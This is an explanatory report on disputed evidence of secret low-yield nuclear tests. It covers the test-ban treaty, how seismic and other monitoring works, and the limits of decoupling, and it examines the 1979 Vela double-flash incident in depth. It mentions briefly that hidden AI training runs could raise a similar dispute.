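# Disputed Evidence of Secret Low-Yield Nuclear Tests, and What It Suggests for Hidden AI Training Runs

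## What does the test ban forbid, and what can its monitors detect?

The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty of 1996 (CTBT) bans all nuclear explosions, and a worldwide network of sensors monitors for violations. The network detects large underground tests, including all six that North Korea declared between 2006 and 2017. It might miss a low-yield test, a nuclear explosion below about 500 tonnes of TNT equivalent, which may produce only a faint tremor or a trace of radioactive gas, or no signal at all. Since 1979, governments have several times suspected or accused others of such tests on evidence too weak to prove or disprove the charge. The cases include a flash recorded by an American satellite in 1979, a tremor under the Kara Sea in 1997, radioactive traces near North Korea in 2010, and American accusations against Russia in 2019 and China in February 2026. A similar dispute could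 arise over artificial intelligence if one government accused another, or a company, of hiding a large training run, the weeks or months of computation that produce an AI model.

All the nuclear disputes depend on where the line lies between a permitted experiment and a forbidden explosion, and on how small an explosion instruments can pick out from the background.

### Fission, criticality and yield

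A nuclear explosion gets its energy from fission, the splitting of heavy atomic nuclei. When a neutron strikes a nucleus of uranium-235 or plutonium-239, the usual fissile materials, the nucleus can split, releasing energy and two or three new neutrons that may split other nuclei. Whether this chain reaction grows or dies out depends on how many of the new neutrons hit another nucleus before they escape from the metal. If each fission causes, on average, fewer than one further fission, the material is subcritical and the reaction dies out. If it causes exactly one, the material is critical and the reaction stays constant, as in a power reactor running steadily. If it causes more than one, the material is supercritical and the reaction grows with each generation.

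An implosion bomb becomes supercritical when chemical explosives squeeze a ball or shell of plutonium. The nuclei move closer together, fewer neutrons escape, and the reaction multiplies until the heat blows the metal apart. The yield is the energy released, expressed as the mass of TNT that would release as much. According to the National Research Council's *The Comprehensive Nuclear Test Ban Treaty* (2012), a review by a committee of American specialists, fission of 0.12 milligrams of uranium or plutonium gives a yield of 2 kilograms, while the Nagasaki bomb fissioned 1.2 kilograms of plutonium, ten million times as much. A designer can choose almost any yield in between by using less fissile material, so there is no sharp physical threshold above criticality.

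### What a designer learns at each size of test

In a subcritical experiment, explosives compress real plutonium, but there is too little of it, or the compression is too weak, to sustain a chain reaction. Weapons scientists learn how the metal behaves under extreme pressure and whether the explosive charges squeeze it evenly. The committee judged that such experiments are enough for a country new to nuclear weapons to develop a simple, bulky and inefficient fission weapon.

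A hydronuclear test goes just past criticality. The core may melt but does not get hot enough to explode like a bomb, according to Cochran and Paine's *The Role of Hydronuclear Tests and Other Low-Yield Nuclear Explosions* (1995). The test's main use is to check "one-point safety", meaning that a warhead gives almost no nuclear yield if its explosive goes off at a single spot, as it might in a fire or a crash. It also lets a designer measure how fast the neutrons multiply, and so correct the computer codes that predict full yield. American practice put the upper limit at about 2 kilograms of TNT equivalent and Russian practice put it at 100 kilograms, a difference that has added to suspicion ever since.

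In the United States, Los Alamos carried out 35 hydronuclear tests and its sister laboratory Livermore 11 during a moratorium on testing from 1958 to 1961. President Eisenhower had ruled that such experiments were not weapon tests. The largest fission release was equivalent to about 5 grams of TNT. According to the Los Alamos report *Hydronuclear experiments*, the tests exposed safety faults in weapons of the time, and designers could correct some of these faults only after full testing resumed. The Soviet Union carried out at least 85 hydronuclear tests at its Semipalatinsk site between 1958 and 1989. Viktor Mikhailov, a former Russian minister of atomic energy, classed any test with a yield under one tonne of TNT as a laboratory experiment and left it out of the official catalogue of Soviet tests.

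With tests of about one to 100 tonnes, a country with testing experience can develop low-yield weapons without fusion boosting. Safety tests that go wrong can also produce yields in this range or above it. Cochran and Paine noted that some American safety tests exceeded their 1.8-kilogram limit by tens or hundreds of tonnes. A 50-tonne explosion alone therefore doesn't show that anyone intended one that large.

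Tests between 100 tonnes and a kilotonne (1,000 tonnes) are more useful. An experienced state can use them to proof-test compact weapons and confirm some implosion designs that it has never fired. Cochran and Paine wrote that designers can begin to study fusion at 100 to 200 tonnes. This matters for boosted weapons, in which a little fusion fuel in the core supplies extra neutrons and raises the yield. The National Research Council concluded that Russia and China would want several tests of multiple kilotonnes before they deployed a new strategic warhead outside their past test experience, and that monitors would probably detect those tests.

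Experts disagree about how much a state would gain by cheating with the smallest tests. The committee found no significant advantage in testing below one tonne, though it said Russia, which has long experience with such experiments, might get some benefit in maintaining its stockpile. Cochran and Paine, who worked for the Natural Resources Defense Council, an environmental group that wanted the strictest possible ban, judged hydronuclear tests to be of marginal use for keeping old weapons reliable but useful to a country working on its first design.

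### The zero-yield standard

The CTBT bans nuclear weapon test explosions and all other nuclear explosions, but its negotiators chose not to define "explosion". During the talks in 1995, the nuclear powers privately discussed how much yield they could still be allowed, and they disagreed widely. By Cochran and Paine's account, the United States wanted to keep experiments with yields up to 1.8 kilograms, Britain reportedly up to some 45 kilograms, Russia tests of tens of tonnes, and France tests of 100 to 200 tonnes. Some officials in Washington favoured a threshold of 300 tonnes.

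The negotiators settled on zero yield. In 2011 the US State Department published a list of statements by the five recognised nuclear powers and concluded that all parties had understood the treaty to prohibit a test explosion with any nuclear yield. *U.S. Accuses China of Nuclear Test, Preparations* (Liang, 2026) defines the ban as covering any explosion that produces a self-sustaining, supercritical chain reaction. This zero-yield standard allows subcritical experiments but prohibits supercritical tests, even with a yield of one gram.

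"Zero yield" is a slightly misleading name, because a subcritical experiment can also release some fission energy. According to the State Department's analysis, the treaty prohibits explosions but not other releases of nuclear energy, so reactors, laser fusion and subcritical experiments remain lawful. According to a commentary in Physics Today, subcritical experiments that scientists irradiate with neutrons from outside fall between clearly permitted and clearly forbidden experiments.

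It is less certain that everyone applies the standard than that everyone accepted it. Jeffrey Lewis, an arms control specialist at Middlebury College, suggested in NPR's *The U.S. claims China is conducting secret nuclear tests* (2026) that Russia and China may take the undefined word to allow small chain reactions. The National Research Council also recorded a dispute over whether Russia considers yields of up to 100 kilograms compliant. A Chinese weapons official told two members of the Council's committee that China does no hydronuclear tests. If Lewis is right, a government could set off small chain reactions and still sincerely deny having tested.

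The committee found that distant sensors would probably not detect a hydronuclear test inside a properly built steel vessel, and that even persistent on-site monitoring might not distinguish it from a subcritical experiment.

### A treaty not in force

The UN General Assembly adopted the CTBT on 10 September 1996. It takes effect only 180 days after ratification by all of 44 named states, which had nuclear power or research reactors at the time of the negotiations. With Tonga's ratification in July 2026, the treaty had 188 signatories and 179 ratifications, according to the CTBTO (2026), the Vienna organisation that is building the treaty's monitoring system. Ratifications from nine of the 44 were still missing. *UN spotlights nuclear weapon states' refusal to ratify test ban treaty* (2026), in The Korea Times, reports that the United States, China, Iran, Egypt and Israel have signed without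 ratifying, and that India, Pakistan and North Korea have not signed. Russia withdrew its ratification in 2023.

The monitoring network is running, but the treaty's procedures for following up a suspicion have no legal force. The two most important are a formal process of consultation and clarification, through which governments could ask the accused state about a suspicious event and expect an answer, and on-site inspection, in which an international team could search an area of up to 1,000 square kilometres. In February 2026 Robert Floyd, who heads the CTBTO, reported that his organisation had found no event consistent with a nuclear test on the day in June 2020 that the United States had named. He added that the mechanisms for dealing with smaller explosions become available only when the treaty enters into force.

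### How the monitors work

The International Monitoring System (IMS) uses four technologies. Its 170 seismic stations, 50 of them primary and the rest auxiliary, measure vibrations in the ground and are its main means of detecting underground tests. Eleven hydroacoustic stations record sound travelling through the oceans. Sixty infrasound stations measure pressure waves in the air at frequencies too low for people to hear. Eighty radionuclide stations filter air for radioactive particles, and half of them are also meant to measure radioactive xenon, a gas that fission produces. Including laboratories, the IMS is planned to have 337 facilities, of which the CTBTO had certified 307 by July 2026. The IMS has no satellites. Individual governments, chiefly the United States, own the orbiting detectors for flashes and radiation. The US monitoring system is better than the IMS in many places but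 largely secret.

A signal has to pass four stages before anyone can call it a nuclear test, and disputes usually begin when it gets stuck partway.

Analysts detect an event by tracing waves picked up at several stations to one source. A good station may register hundreds of signals a day. The National Research Council counted about 21 seismic events a day worldwide above magnitude 4, and roughly ten times as many for each whole step down in magnitude.

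Analysts next locate the source by comparing the signal's arrival times at different stations and solving for the point and moment of origin. This gives them an area, usually an ellipse, where the source probably lies, and sometimes a depth. A source more than 10 kilometres down is very unlikely to be a bomb, so a depth estimate can end the inquiry quickly.

Analysts distinguish explosions from earthquakes by the mix of seismic waves. P waves push and pull the rock along their direction of travel, like sound, and arrive first. S waves shake it sideways and move at about 60 percent of the speed of P waves. An explosion makes strong P waves because it pushes outward in all directions, while an earthquake makes strong S waves because rock slips along a fault. Analysts compute the P/S ratio, the strength of the P waves relative to the S waves, at high frequencies and at stations within about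 1,600 kilometres. A high ratio points to an explosion. For larger events recorded farther away, they compare the waves that pass through the Earth's body with those that travel along its surface, but at small magnitudes the surface waves are too weak to distinguish from the noise.

The P/S ratio has weaknesses that matter for small events. In regions of active faulting, the crust absorbs S waves more than P waves, which can make an earthquake look more like an explosion. Liang reported that NORSAR, the Norwegian seismological foundation, has cautioned that natural earthquakes can produce patterns similar to those of explosions, especially when observations come from a single good station. Even a perfect ratio would not distinguish a nuclear test from a chemical explosion, such as a mine blast, because both push outward.

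Proving that an explosion was nuclear generally requires detecting its radioactive products. In Science News' *If another country tested nuclear weapons, here's how we'd know*, Thorne Lay, a seismologist at the University of California, Santa Cruz, made a partial exception for explosions above about magnitude 6, because a chemical blast that large is very hard to arrange. That reasoning doesn't apply to explosions of a few hundred tonnes, since industry sets off chemical charges of comparable size. For these, proof depends on fission products that escape through cracks above the explosion. Lay called such leaks very common, but they are not certain, and xenon must be interpreted carefully because reactors also release it.

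The treaty gives the CTBTO only the first two tasks. The organisation detects and locates events, filters out those that clearly look like earthquakes, and offers technical help on request. The member states decide what an event was and who caused it, so the body that all sides have most reason to trust has no mandate to make that judgment.

### From magnitude to yield

Seismologists estimate the size of an underground explosion from its body-wave magnitude, written mb, which they calculate from the height of the P waves. The scale is logarithmic, so one unit less means waves ten times smaller. For explosions fired in close contact with hard rock, the National Research Council gave this relation for the Chinese test site at Lop Nur, for eastern Kazakhstan and for northern India:

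mb = 4.45 + 0.75 × log₁₀(Y)

where Y is the yield in kilotonnes. For 500 tonnes, Y is 0.5 and its logarithm is −0.30, so mb = 4.45 − 0.23, or about 4.2.

The constant 4.45 reflects how well the local rock carries P waves. It is 4.30 at Novaya Zemlya, the Russian Arctic site, and 4.05 in Nevada, where the ground absorbs more of the waves. The same 500 tonnes would register at about 4.1 at Novaya Zemlya and 3.8 in Nevada. A magnitude of 4.2 therefore means 500 tonnes at Lop Nur but about 1.7 kilotonnes in Nevada.

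The slope of 0.75 comes from past tests, mostly above a kilotonne, which engineers buried deeper as the yield rose. A tiny secret test would not follow that rule, so below magnitude 4 the committee used a slope of 1.0, which gives larger yields. For a magnitude 3 event at Lop Nur, a slope of 0.75 gives about 12 tonnes and a slope of 1.0 gives about 35. Published yields for very small events are at least that uncertain, even if the tester did not try to muffle the blast.

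Robert Floyd said for the CTBTO in February 2026 that the IMS can detect explosions of about 500 tonnes and above, roughly 3 percent of the Hiroshima bomb. The National Research Council calculated that the 38 primary stations sending data in late 2007 had a 90 percent chance of detecting and locating an event of magnitude 3.4 in Asia, Europe, North Africa and North America, and of 3.8 elsewhere. Those magnitudes correspond to about 90 and 200 tonnes in rock that carries seismic waves well. In ground like Nevada's, however, magnitude 3.8 corresponds to some 560 tonnes, so the CTBTO's number is a reasonable one to promise for the whole planet. Lay's rule of thumb, about magnitude 4 or one kilotonne, is higher because he meant the size at which seismologists anywhere can also tell the event from an earthquake.

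Detection thresholds are much lower at known test sites. The committee estimated that nearby stations and comparison with recordings of earlier explosions lowered the threshold at Novaya Zemlya to between 5 and 15 tonnes. Anna Péczeli and Bruce Goodwin, two analysts at Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory, wrote in 2020 that such comparison could lower the IMS's own threshold at known sites to a few tonnes or less. The 500-tonne figure is therefore a poor guide to what can be detected at Lop Nur. But a lower threshold there provides only notice of an event and its rough location, and the other two stages remain as hard as before.

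### Decoupling

A tester can also weaken the seismic signal by setting off the device in the middle of a large underground cavity instead of tight against the rock, a method called decoupling. Much of the energy then raises the pressure of the gas in the cavity, and if the cavity is large enough, its walls flex without cracking and pass on only weak waves. Seismologists describe the effect with a decoupling factor, the true yield divided by the yield estimated from the waves.

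The best measured decoupling factor is 70, give or take 8, from the American Sterling test of 1966. In that test, a 380-tonne explosion in a salt cavity left by an earlier 5.3-kilotonne bomb produced seismic waves that matched those of a well-coupled 5.4-tonne explosion. A larger Soviet test in salt at Azgir in 1976 achieved a factor of only 10 to 20. For hard rock, the committee adopted a factor of 20 to 40. That estimate is uncertain because it is based on tests with chemical charges of ten tonnes or less, and no one is known to have tried a decoupled nuclear explosion in hard rock.

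If the 500-tonne explosion were disguised in hard rock, cutting its apparent yield by a factor of 20 to 40, it would look like 12 to 25 tonnes. At Lop Nur, that means a magnitude of roughly 2.55 to 2.85, compared with 4.2 undisguised. In salt, with a factor of 70, it would look like 7 tonnes and register about 2.3. Without recordings of earlier explosions to compare against, the IMS on its own would probably miss these disguised tests. By the committee's figures, regional networks detect about one event in ten at magnitude 2.2 and nine in ten at 2.8, so the hard-rock test would fall in the range where detection goes from doubtful to likely.

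The cavity needed for decoupling must grow in proportion to the yield, and a team has to dig it and get rid of the rock without anyone noticing. Fractured walls may leak gases that would prove the blast was nuclear. The muffling also works less well at the high frequencies that nearby stations record. The tester cannot know beforehand how much muffling the cavity will provide, so a prudent tester would plan for the low end of the range. The committee judged that decoupling could hide a test of at most a few hundred tonnes at well-monitored places. It thought hiding a test among mine blasts was impractical above 10 to 50 tonnes.

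Repeated tests are also harder to hide. A state that wants a 90 percent chance of hiding a test must keep the yield to about a third of what monitors would detect 90 percent of the time. If it tests twice at that yield, its chance of hiding both tests falls to 81 percent, and with a third test, its chance of hiding all three falls to 73 percent.

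## What did the Vela satellite see in September 1979?

At 00:53 UTC on 22 September 1979, the American satellite Vela 6911 recorded a double flash of light from somewhere over the South Atlantic or the southern Indian Ocean. A nuclear explosion in open air produces such a flash, and scientists knew of nothing else that matched it in both brightness and timing. The United States had launched the Vela satellites between 1963 and 1970 to detect violations of the Partial Test Ban Treaty of 1963, which prohibits nuclear explosions in the atmosphere. Israel and South Africa, the two countries that soon came under suspicion, were both parties to the treaty. No state has admitted to an explosion, and specialists still disagree about whether there was one.

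### The double flash

In 2017 Christopher Wright, of the Australian Defence Force Academy, and Lars-Erik De Geer, a retired Swedish specialist who had worked for the CTBTO, published a new analysis of the signal, *The 22 September 1979 Vela Incident*. They attribute the double flash to changes in how much light can pass through the air around the bomb.

A nuclear explosion releases its energy within about a microsecond and turns the bomb into plasma at about ten million degrees. X-rays from the plasma heat the surrounding air to about a million degrees, creating a fireball that drives a shock wave outwards. The fireball's glowing surface brightens as it grows and dims as it cools. At first growth has the larger effect, so the light reaches a peak in a fraction of a millisecond. The light then fades as the surface cools, because the shocked air is opaque and hides the much hotter gas behind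 it. As the shock front keeps expanding, it becomes transparent, light from the interior escapes, and the brightness rises to a second peak at around 6,000 degrees. The second pulse lasts about a hundred times as long as the first and carries 99 percent of their combined energy.

The minimum and the second peak come later in larger explosions, so analysts can estimate the yield from the timing alone, whether the energy came from fission or fusion.

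Vela 6911 carried two bhangmeters to detect these flashes. A bhangmeter is a light sensor that starts recording when light is bright enough and brightens fast enough. The two were about 30 centimetres apart on the side of the satellite facing the Earth, 110,000 kilometres away, and one was more sensitive than the other. At that distance, both should receive the same light from an explosion, so their readings should differ only by an amount that engineers can predict from their sensitivities.

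On 22 September both sensors triggered. The light fell to its minimum at 5 milliseconds and reached its second peak at 53 milliseconds, which suggests a yield of one to two kilotonnes. Several methods of estimating the yield agreed with one another about as well as they had for earlier small explosions.

The location was much less certain, because the light was too faint to trigger a separate sensor meant for finding the position of an explosion. This left a search area several thousand kilometres across. Two other working Vela satellites recorded nothing, and neither did two early-warning satellites whose view partly overlapped. Wright and De Geer suggest that the flash was outside their view or that thick cloud dimmed it. Even so, the optical evidence comes from a single satellite. It was ten years old and more than two years past its design life, according to *New Evidence on 22 September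 1979 Vela Event* (Burr and Cohen, 2016), a collection of declassified American papers with commentary.

### The Ruina panel's case

In late October 1979 Frank Press, President Carter's science adviser, appointed eight scientists to assess the signal. Their chairman was Jack Ruina, an engineering professor at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) and a former head of the Pentagon's advanced research agency. The panel reached tentative conclusions by January 1980 and delivered its report in May. The panel could not calculate the likelihood of an explosion, but its members collectively judged that the signal "was probably not from a nuclear explosion".

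The panel doubted that the signal came from a nuclear explosion mainly because the two sensors disagreed. It plotted one sensor's readings against the other's, moment by moment. Twelve earlier nuclear explosions recorded by Vela 6911 all followed a narrow curve on this plot, because a given brightness always produced the same pair of readings. The first pulse of the September signal followed the curve too, but the second departed from it because the more sensitive sensor recorded too much light relative to the other. The sensors were 30 centimetres apart, so a small object a few metres away could cause this mismatch, but a flash 110,000 kilometres away could not.

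The panel also had reason to think that something near the satellites produced odd flashes. The Vela fleet had recorded hundreds of thousands of triggers from lightning, cosmic rays and other ordinary causes, plus about a hundred unexplained signals that analysts called the "zoo". A few of these had two pulses. The panel proposed that a small meteoroid had struck the satellite and knocked loose a spray of particles. The first few particles to drift past the sensors would have reflected sunlight in a short pulse, and a larger, slower cloud would have produced a long one. As a precedent, the panel cited the Pioneer 10 space probe, whose optical dust detector had triggered about a hundred times more often than its impact detector. Debris from small impacts elsewhere on the probe could explain the difference.

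Searches for confirmation had also failed. American air-sampling flights across the Southern Hemisphere found no fresh fission products, and seismic records did not help. In mid-November, scientists in New Zealand reported short-lived radioactive substances in rainwater. Ten days later, their institute withdrew the finding because new measurements did not confirm it and other radioactive material had contaminated the original samples.

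The panel held its meteoroid explanation tentatively. In January it favoured sunlight reflected from a meteoroid or a piece of debris passing the satellite, and by May it favoured debris from an impact. One member told a reporter from *Science* that he had begun with odds of four to one in favour of an explosion and ended with four to one against, which still left a 20 percent chance of a secret nuclear test.

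### Dissent inside the government

Three advisers whom the CIA had asked to look at the data had already reached a different view. They were Harold Agnew, a former director of Los Alamos; Stephen Lukasik, a former head of the same Pentagon agency that Ruina had run; and Richard Garwin, an IBM physicist who had helped to design the hydrogen bomb. By 10 October they had found the signals consistent with a nuclear explosion in the atmosphere, though they noted that the sensor readings agreed with each other less than usual. They added that testing at night was unusual and that the yield was probably lower than the designers had expected.

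By 22 October, the intelligence agencies had concluded with high confidence that an explosion had taken place, according to a White House paper quoted in the second part of De Geer and Wright's *The 22 September 1979 Vela Incident* (2018). An interagency study in December assumed that the event was nuclear. Scientists at Los Alamos, Livermore and the Naval Research Laboratory rejected the zoo explanation. Stansfield Turner, who directed the CIA in 1979, told Avner Cohen in the 1990s that he had never taken the Ruina panel seriously.

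The sharpest criticism of the panel's report came from Jack Varona, a senior official at the Defense Intelligence Agency (DIA). Martin (1980), in *Naval Research Laboratory NRL Analysis of Data Relevant to 22 September 1979*, a State Department memorandum, recorded his opinion that the report was a politically motivated whitewash based on flimsy evidence. Varona put most weight on sounds that Navy hydrophones had picked up in the ocean, which he believed were unique to nuclear explosions at sea. He explained the missing fallout by arguing that a small explosion near the surface of a remote ocean would not necessarily leave debris that aircraft could find.

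### Why Richard Garwin changed his mind

Garwin's view is useful because he served on both panels and changed his mind. On 18 October 1979 he wrote to Agnew and Lukasik that he "would bet 2 to 1" in favour of a nuclear explosion. In the same letter he proposed that a larger group of sceptical experts examine whether natural events could have combined to imitate one. He and three of the men he had suggested then sat on the Ruina panel.

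Garwin explained his change of mind forty years later in *More from a Ruina-panel Member* (2019). He recalled telling the CIA that it was too soon to judge, but officials there said they had to tell the President something, so he offered odds. His view changed after he joined the Ruina panel, where he saw many of the zoo signals and the plot in which the September signal stood apart from earlier explosions. More time had also passed without firm confirmation.

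Garwin also distrusted some of the arguments for an explosion. He wrote that a DIA representative had used a method that would have counted any random data as support for an explosion. A Los Alamos scientist had linked the flash to a disturbance in the upper atmosphere that the Arecibo radio telescope in Puerto Rico recorded that day. Garwin explained to him that he had the geometry backwards, because a disturbance from the South Atlantic would reach the telescope's two detection directions with a smaller time difference than he had assumed.

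### Could a meteoroid have done it?

Wright and De Geer checked whether the panel's explanation fit the shape of the satellite. Vela 6911 had 26 sides, with solar panels on 24 and the bhangmeters on one of the other two. Only debris from the six neighbouring solar panels could have entered the sensors' view quickly, so at most about a quarter of random impacts on the solar panels could fit the explanation.

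Most of the debris from those six panels would have moved away from the sensors' view. When a fast particle hits brittle material such as a solar cell, up to 90 percent of the ejected mass flies off at right angles to the surface, and these panels sloped away from the sensors' side by about 30 degrees. The rest would have sprayed out in a cone of hundreds or thousands of fragments, with no obvious reason to arrive in two separate groups. For the first pulses to be near-identical, the debris also had to be more than 1.5 metres from the sensors, but fragments leaving at low angles would have passed closer than that.

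Government contractors tried in 1980 to reproduce the signal with a single object. They needed a particle about a millimetre across, with a reflecting facet of about five thousandths of a millimetre, turning slowly on two axes and drifting away from the satellite at one metre per second. They judged this "conceivable, but so improbable as to stress reason". Two passing meteoroids would have had to arrive within 10 milliseconds of each other, which the analysts expected about once in a billion years. The panel's cloud of debris was not tested this way because nobody had modelled it.

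The zoo offers less support than the panel suggested. No other zoo signal had a first pulse like that of a confirmed nuclear test, and none lasted longer than about 300 milliseconds, compared with 380 for the September signal. Wright and De Geer also estimated how rare the signal would be among zoo events. Of 83 such events, 39 were in its range of brightness or fainter, and 3 lasted longer than 100 milliseconds. If brightness and duration are independent, the probability that a zoo event meets both conditions is 39/83 × 3/83, or 0.017. They took this to mean one event in about 5,000, but it is one in 59, so the shape of the first pulse is a stronger argument that the signal was extraordinary than its faintness and duration, which aren't enough on their own.

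That leaves the disagreement between the sensors, for which Wright and De Geer revived an explanation from a 1980 Sandia National Laboratory report. Sunlight reflected from the Earth and parts of the satellite constantly reached the bhangmeters. A circuit cancelled this background light until a flash triggered the sensors, then switched off to avoid distorting the recording. The satellite turned once every 64 seconds, so the background could rise or fall during a recording. In earlier explosions this effect usually appeared after about 100 milliseconds, and the panel cut off its comparison curves there. In tests after September 1979, however, it sometimes began at 10 to 20 milliseconds, and once at 2. It was also generally larger on the more sensitive sensor. An early rise in the background could therefore have distorted the second pulse of a real explosion.

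The panel had briefly considered stray light and thought it an unlikely cause, but it did not mention in its report that Vela 6911 had lost the second half of every bhangmeter recording from July 1972 to March 1978 because of a memory fault. The satellite had last made a complete recording of an explosion with both sensors in June 1972. It detected one more confirmed explosion before the September flash, in December 1978, but that one was too faint to trigger the less sensitive sensor. The panel's comparison curves were therefore more than seven years old, and nobody knew what an explosion recorded by the satellite in its 1979 condition would look like.

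The nuclear explanation also has unresolved problems. The first pulse rose more slowly than in other recorded air bursts. Modellers reproduced the slow rise by surrounding the bomb with about eight tonnes of material, as on a barge, but the model fits well only if the less sensitive sensor was the accurate one. In another model, 100 tonnes of sea water around a one-kilotonne bomb removed the first pulse. An early rise in the background is not proof either, because no one recorded the background by itself during the flash. Wright and De Geer made the meteoroid explanation much less plausible and removed the main objection to an explosion, but some unknown fault could still have produced the signal.

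### Sounds in the southern ocean

The Naval Research Laboratory looked for underwater sound that matched the flash. Low-frequency sound travels well in water, and a deep layer of the ocean can carry it thousands of kilometres with little loss by bending it back towards the layer's middle. Three hydrophones near Ascension Island, in the mid-Atlantic, recorded signals about 110 minutes after the flash. The laboratory traced them to shallow water near the Prince Edward Islands, a South African possession some 2,200 kilometres south-east of Cape Town.

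Linking the later sound to the islands took a good deal of interpretation. Sound crosses the ocean at roughly 1.5 kilometres a second, so a direct signal from the islands, about 6,500 kilometres from Ascension, would have arrived after some 72 minutes. In 110 minutes, sound would cover about 9,900 kilometres, so if the source was at the islands, the later sound must have taken a longer route. Luis Alvarez, a Nobel laureate on the Ruina panel, later described the Navy's method as matching patterns of sound reflected from bays and headlands on the Antarctic coast. He recalled that the panel "quickly discarded" this evidence.

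The Navy accepted a signal only if it met several criteria, which De Geer and Wright list. It had to reach all three hydrophones within the possible travel times, match between each pair, last between 8 and 32 seconds, and have a consistent pattern of frequencies. In a narrow band around 12.5 hertz, it also had to exceed the background by more than 22 decibels, a factor of about 160 in power. Berman (1980), in *Letter from US Naval Research Lab Director Alan Berman on Hydroacoustic Evidence*, told the White House science office that a large explosion appeared to have occurred south of Ascension Island.

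Another difficulty is how well a surface explosion would transmit sound into the deep layer. Garwin cited a 1994 computer study in which about 1.5 percent of the yield of a burst at the water surface went into downward motion of the water. For a two-kilotonne bomb, that is equivalent to 30 tonnes of TNT.

The panel finished its work without the full analysis. The laboratory sent its report of about 300 pages to the White House on 30 June 1980, weeks later, and briefed the panel in December. Garwin wrote in 2019 that the panel would have loved to have the data and that he might "well recognize" the event as a nuclear explosion if he could read the report. He would not do so from a summary alone. He had once served on a committee that examined a police recording said to contain the shots that killed President Kennedy, and a detailed study of the timing showed that the recording did not contain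 them. An outsider would want to know, for instance, how often sounds that meet the Navy's criteria occur on ordinary days.

### Iodine in Australian sheep

Fission produces iodine-131, a radioactive isotope with a half-life of eight days. Rain washes it onto grass, sheep eat the grass, and their thyroid glands concentrate it. Since 1958 a doctor in Melbourne had been sending thyroids from a local slaughterhouse to Lester Van Middlesworth, a professor at the University of Tennessee, who checked them for fallout. An earlier shipment in autumn 1979 had shown nothing unusual, but a sample from sheep slaughtered on 22 October contained iodine-131.

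De Geer and Wright found Van Middlesworth's notebooks and spectra in a US archive. He had measured the October sample for 1,000 minutes on 12 November and recorded a peak at the energy of iodine-131's main gamma ray. The peak was about 3.2 standard deviations above the background, so a random fluctuation of that size is unlikely but possible. Samples from 5 and 12 November showed weaker hints. Adding the three spectra together made the main peak clearer and showed a second one near another iodine-131 energy. When Van Middlesworth measured the same glands again in August 1980, the peaks were gone, as expected if they came from short-lived iodine.

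The measured amounts of iodine were tiny. De Geer and Wright calculated about 1.9 picocuries per gram at the time of slaughter from the peak, and about 0.7 from an earlier, cruder measurement. Van Middlesworth treated anything above 1 picocurie per gram as significant. Iodine released on 22 September would have decayed by a factor of about 80 before he measured it, which helps to explain the weak signal. A confirmed Chinese test in December 1978 could not have been the source, because some 40 half-lives had passed by then.

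Wolfgang Panofsky, another panel member, dismissed the measurements after visiting the laboratory. He reported that the detector had no shielding and reacted to packages that people carried past it. De Geer and Wright reply that he was looking at a different instrument, a large detector used to guard the counting room against contamination. The detector that measured the thyroids was shielded by four inches of lead. Their reply is convincing because an unshielded detector of that size would have registered a background thousands of times higher than Van Middlesworth recorded.

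The strong westerly winds over that part of the ocean are also consistent with a nuclear test. A study of the weather put the sheep in the path of a cloud from the suspected site. According to the NZ Herald, rain fell on their pasture four days after the flash, and the cloud would have passed south of New Zealand. *The Vela Incident*, an account by the South African museum Ditsong, mentions that New Zealand's sheep had no iodine-131, which the cloud's path would explain.

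But finding iodine-131 in a thyroid doesn't establish where it came from, because hospitals use it and reactors can leak it. When Van Middlesworth found small amounts in Welsh sheep in 1978 and 1979, he had to ask about both possible sources. In December 1980 the DIA planned to check whether industrial or pharmaceutical activity near Melbourne could explain the Australian samples. The declassified papers that Burr and Cohen published don't include the result.

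### How much the evidence adds up to

The case for an explosion is strongest when the findings are combined. A fault in the satellite's ageing light sensor could explain the flash, but not the iodine in sheep or the sound in the ocean, so a non-nuclear explanation needs a separate cause for each. De Geer and Wright argue that all three signals came from a similar time and place, and that together they strongly indicate an explosion.

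Their argument is weaker than three independent discoveries would be, because investigators went looking for sounds and fallout after they knew the date of the flash. They also checked rainwater, air samples, seismic records and the upper atmosphere. De Geer and Wright give the Arecibo disturbance a 1-in-50 chance of being a coincidence. Anyone who searches ten unrelated sets of data for a 1-in-50 match has an 18 percent chance of finding at least one by luck. The Navy's laboratory itself saw no connection between the disturbance and the flash.

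A nuclear explosion remains the better explanation, mainly because the flash resembled one so closely and the proposed alternative failed when Wright and De Geer examined it in detail. The sound recordings could make the case close to conclusive, but outside scientists have only summaries of them. Garwin called the 2017 paper good and found much of value in both papers, but he stood by the panel's judgement, subject to new evidence. Burr and Cohen think it was a test. Wikipedia's *Vela incident* now calls the event a nuclear explosion without qualification, which is more certainty than the public evidence supports.

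### Suspects, treaties and a leak

South Africa was the first suspect. In 1977 the Soviet Union had detected what looked like a nuclear test site in the Kalahari Desert, and American intelligence had confirmed it. Hours after officials learned of the flash, Allen Locke, an aide to the non-proliferation envoy Gerard Smith, wrote a paper that discussed how to respond to a possible South African test and did not name Israel.

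Intelligence specialists doubted that South Africa had the skill to build a device with such a small yield. Israel's programme was further along, but few officials knew much about it, and discussing it was close to taboo in Washington. On the day of the flash, Carter wrote in his diary that it was "either South Africa, Israel using a ship at sea, or nothing".

In 1977 Israel denied helping South Africa with nuclear weapons but refused to describe its other nuclear dealings with the country, and Carter decided not to press further. Smith warned at the time that if awkward connections came to light later, critics could accuse the United States of indirect complicity.

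By September 1979 much more was at stake. Carter had overseen the signing of a peace treaty between Egypt and Israel only six months earlier. A confirmed Israeli test would have endangered that treaty and forced him to consider sanctions under American non-proliferation law. A confirmed South African test would have increased pressure for broader sanctions and complicated the ongoing talks on Rhodesia's future.

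Officials spent the next month preparing for the news to get out. By 27 September they had listed what to do in two situations: if they had concluded that a test had occurred but the public did not know, and if the story had broken. On 10 October a State Department official warned that continued silence could look like a cover-up. He also thought that even a 15 to 30 percent chance of a technical malfunction would make a large difference to the response. On 23 October Smith recommended that the government brief Congress, its allies and South Africa before the press found out, but the story reached the press two days later. Smith then told a congressional committee that there was as much evidence against Israel as against South Africa, "i.e., none".

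South Africa denied any knowledge of a test and suggested that an accident on a Soviet submarine had caused the signal. American analysts had already ruled that out, because a reactor accident would not produce such a signal. In January 1980 Secretary of State Cyrus Vance sent the Ruina panel's tentative findings to his diplomats in South Africa, with instructions to reopen nuclear negotiations.

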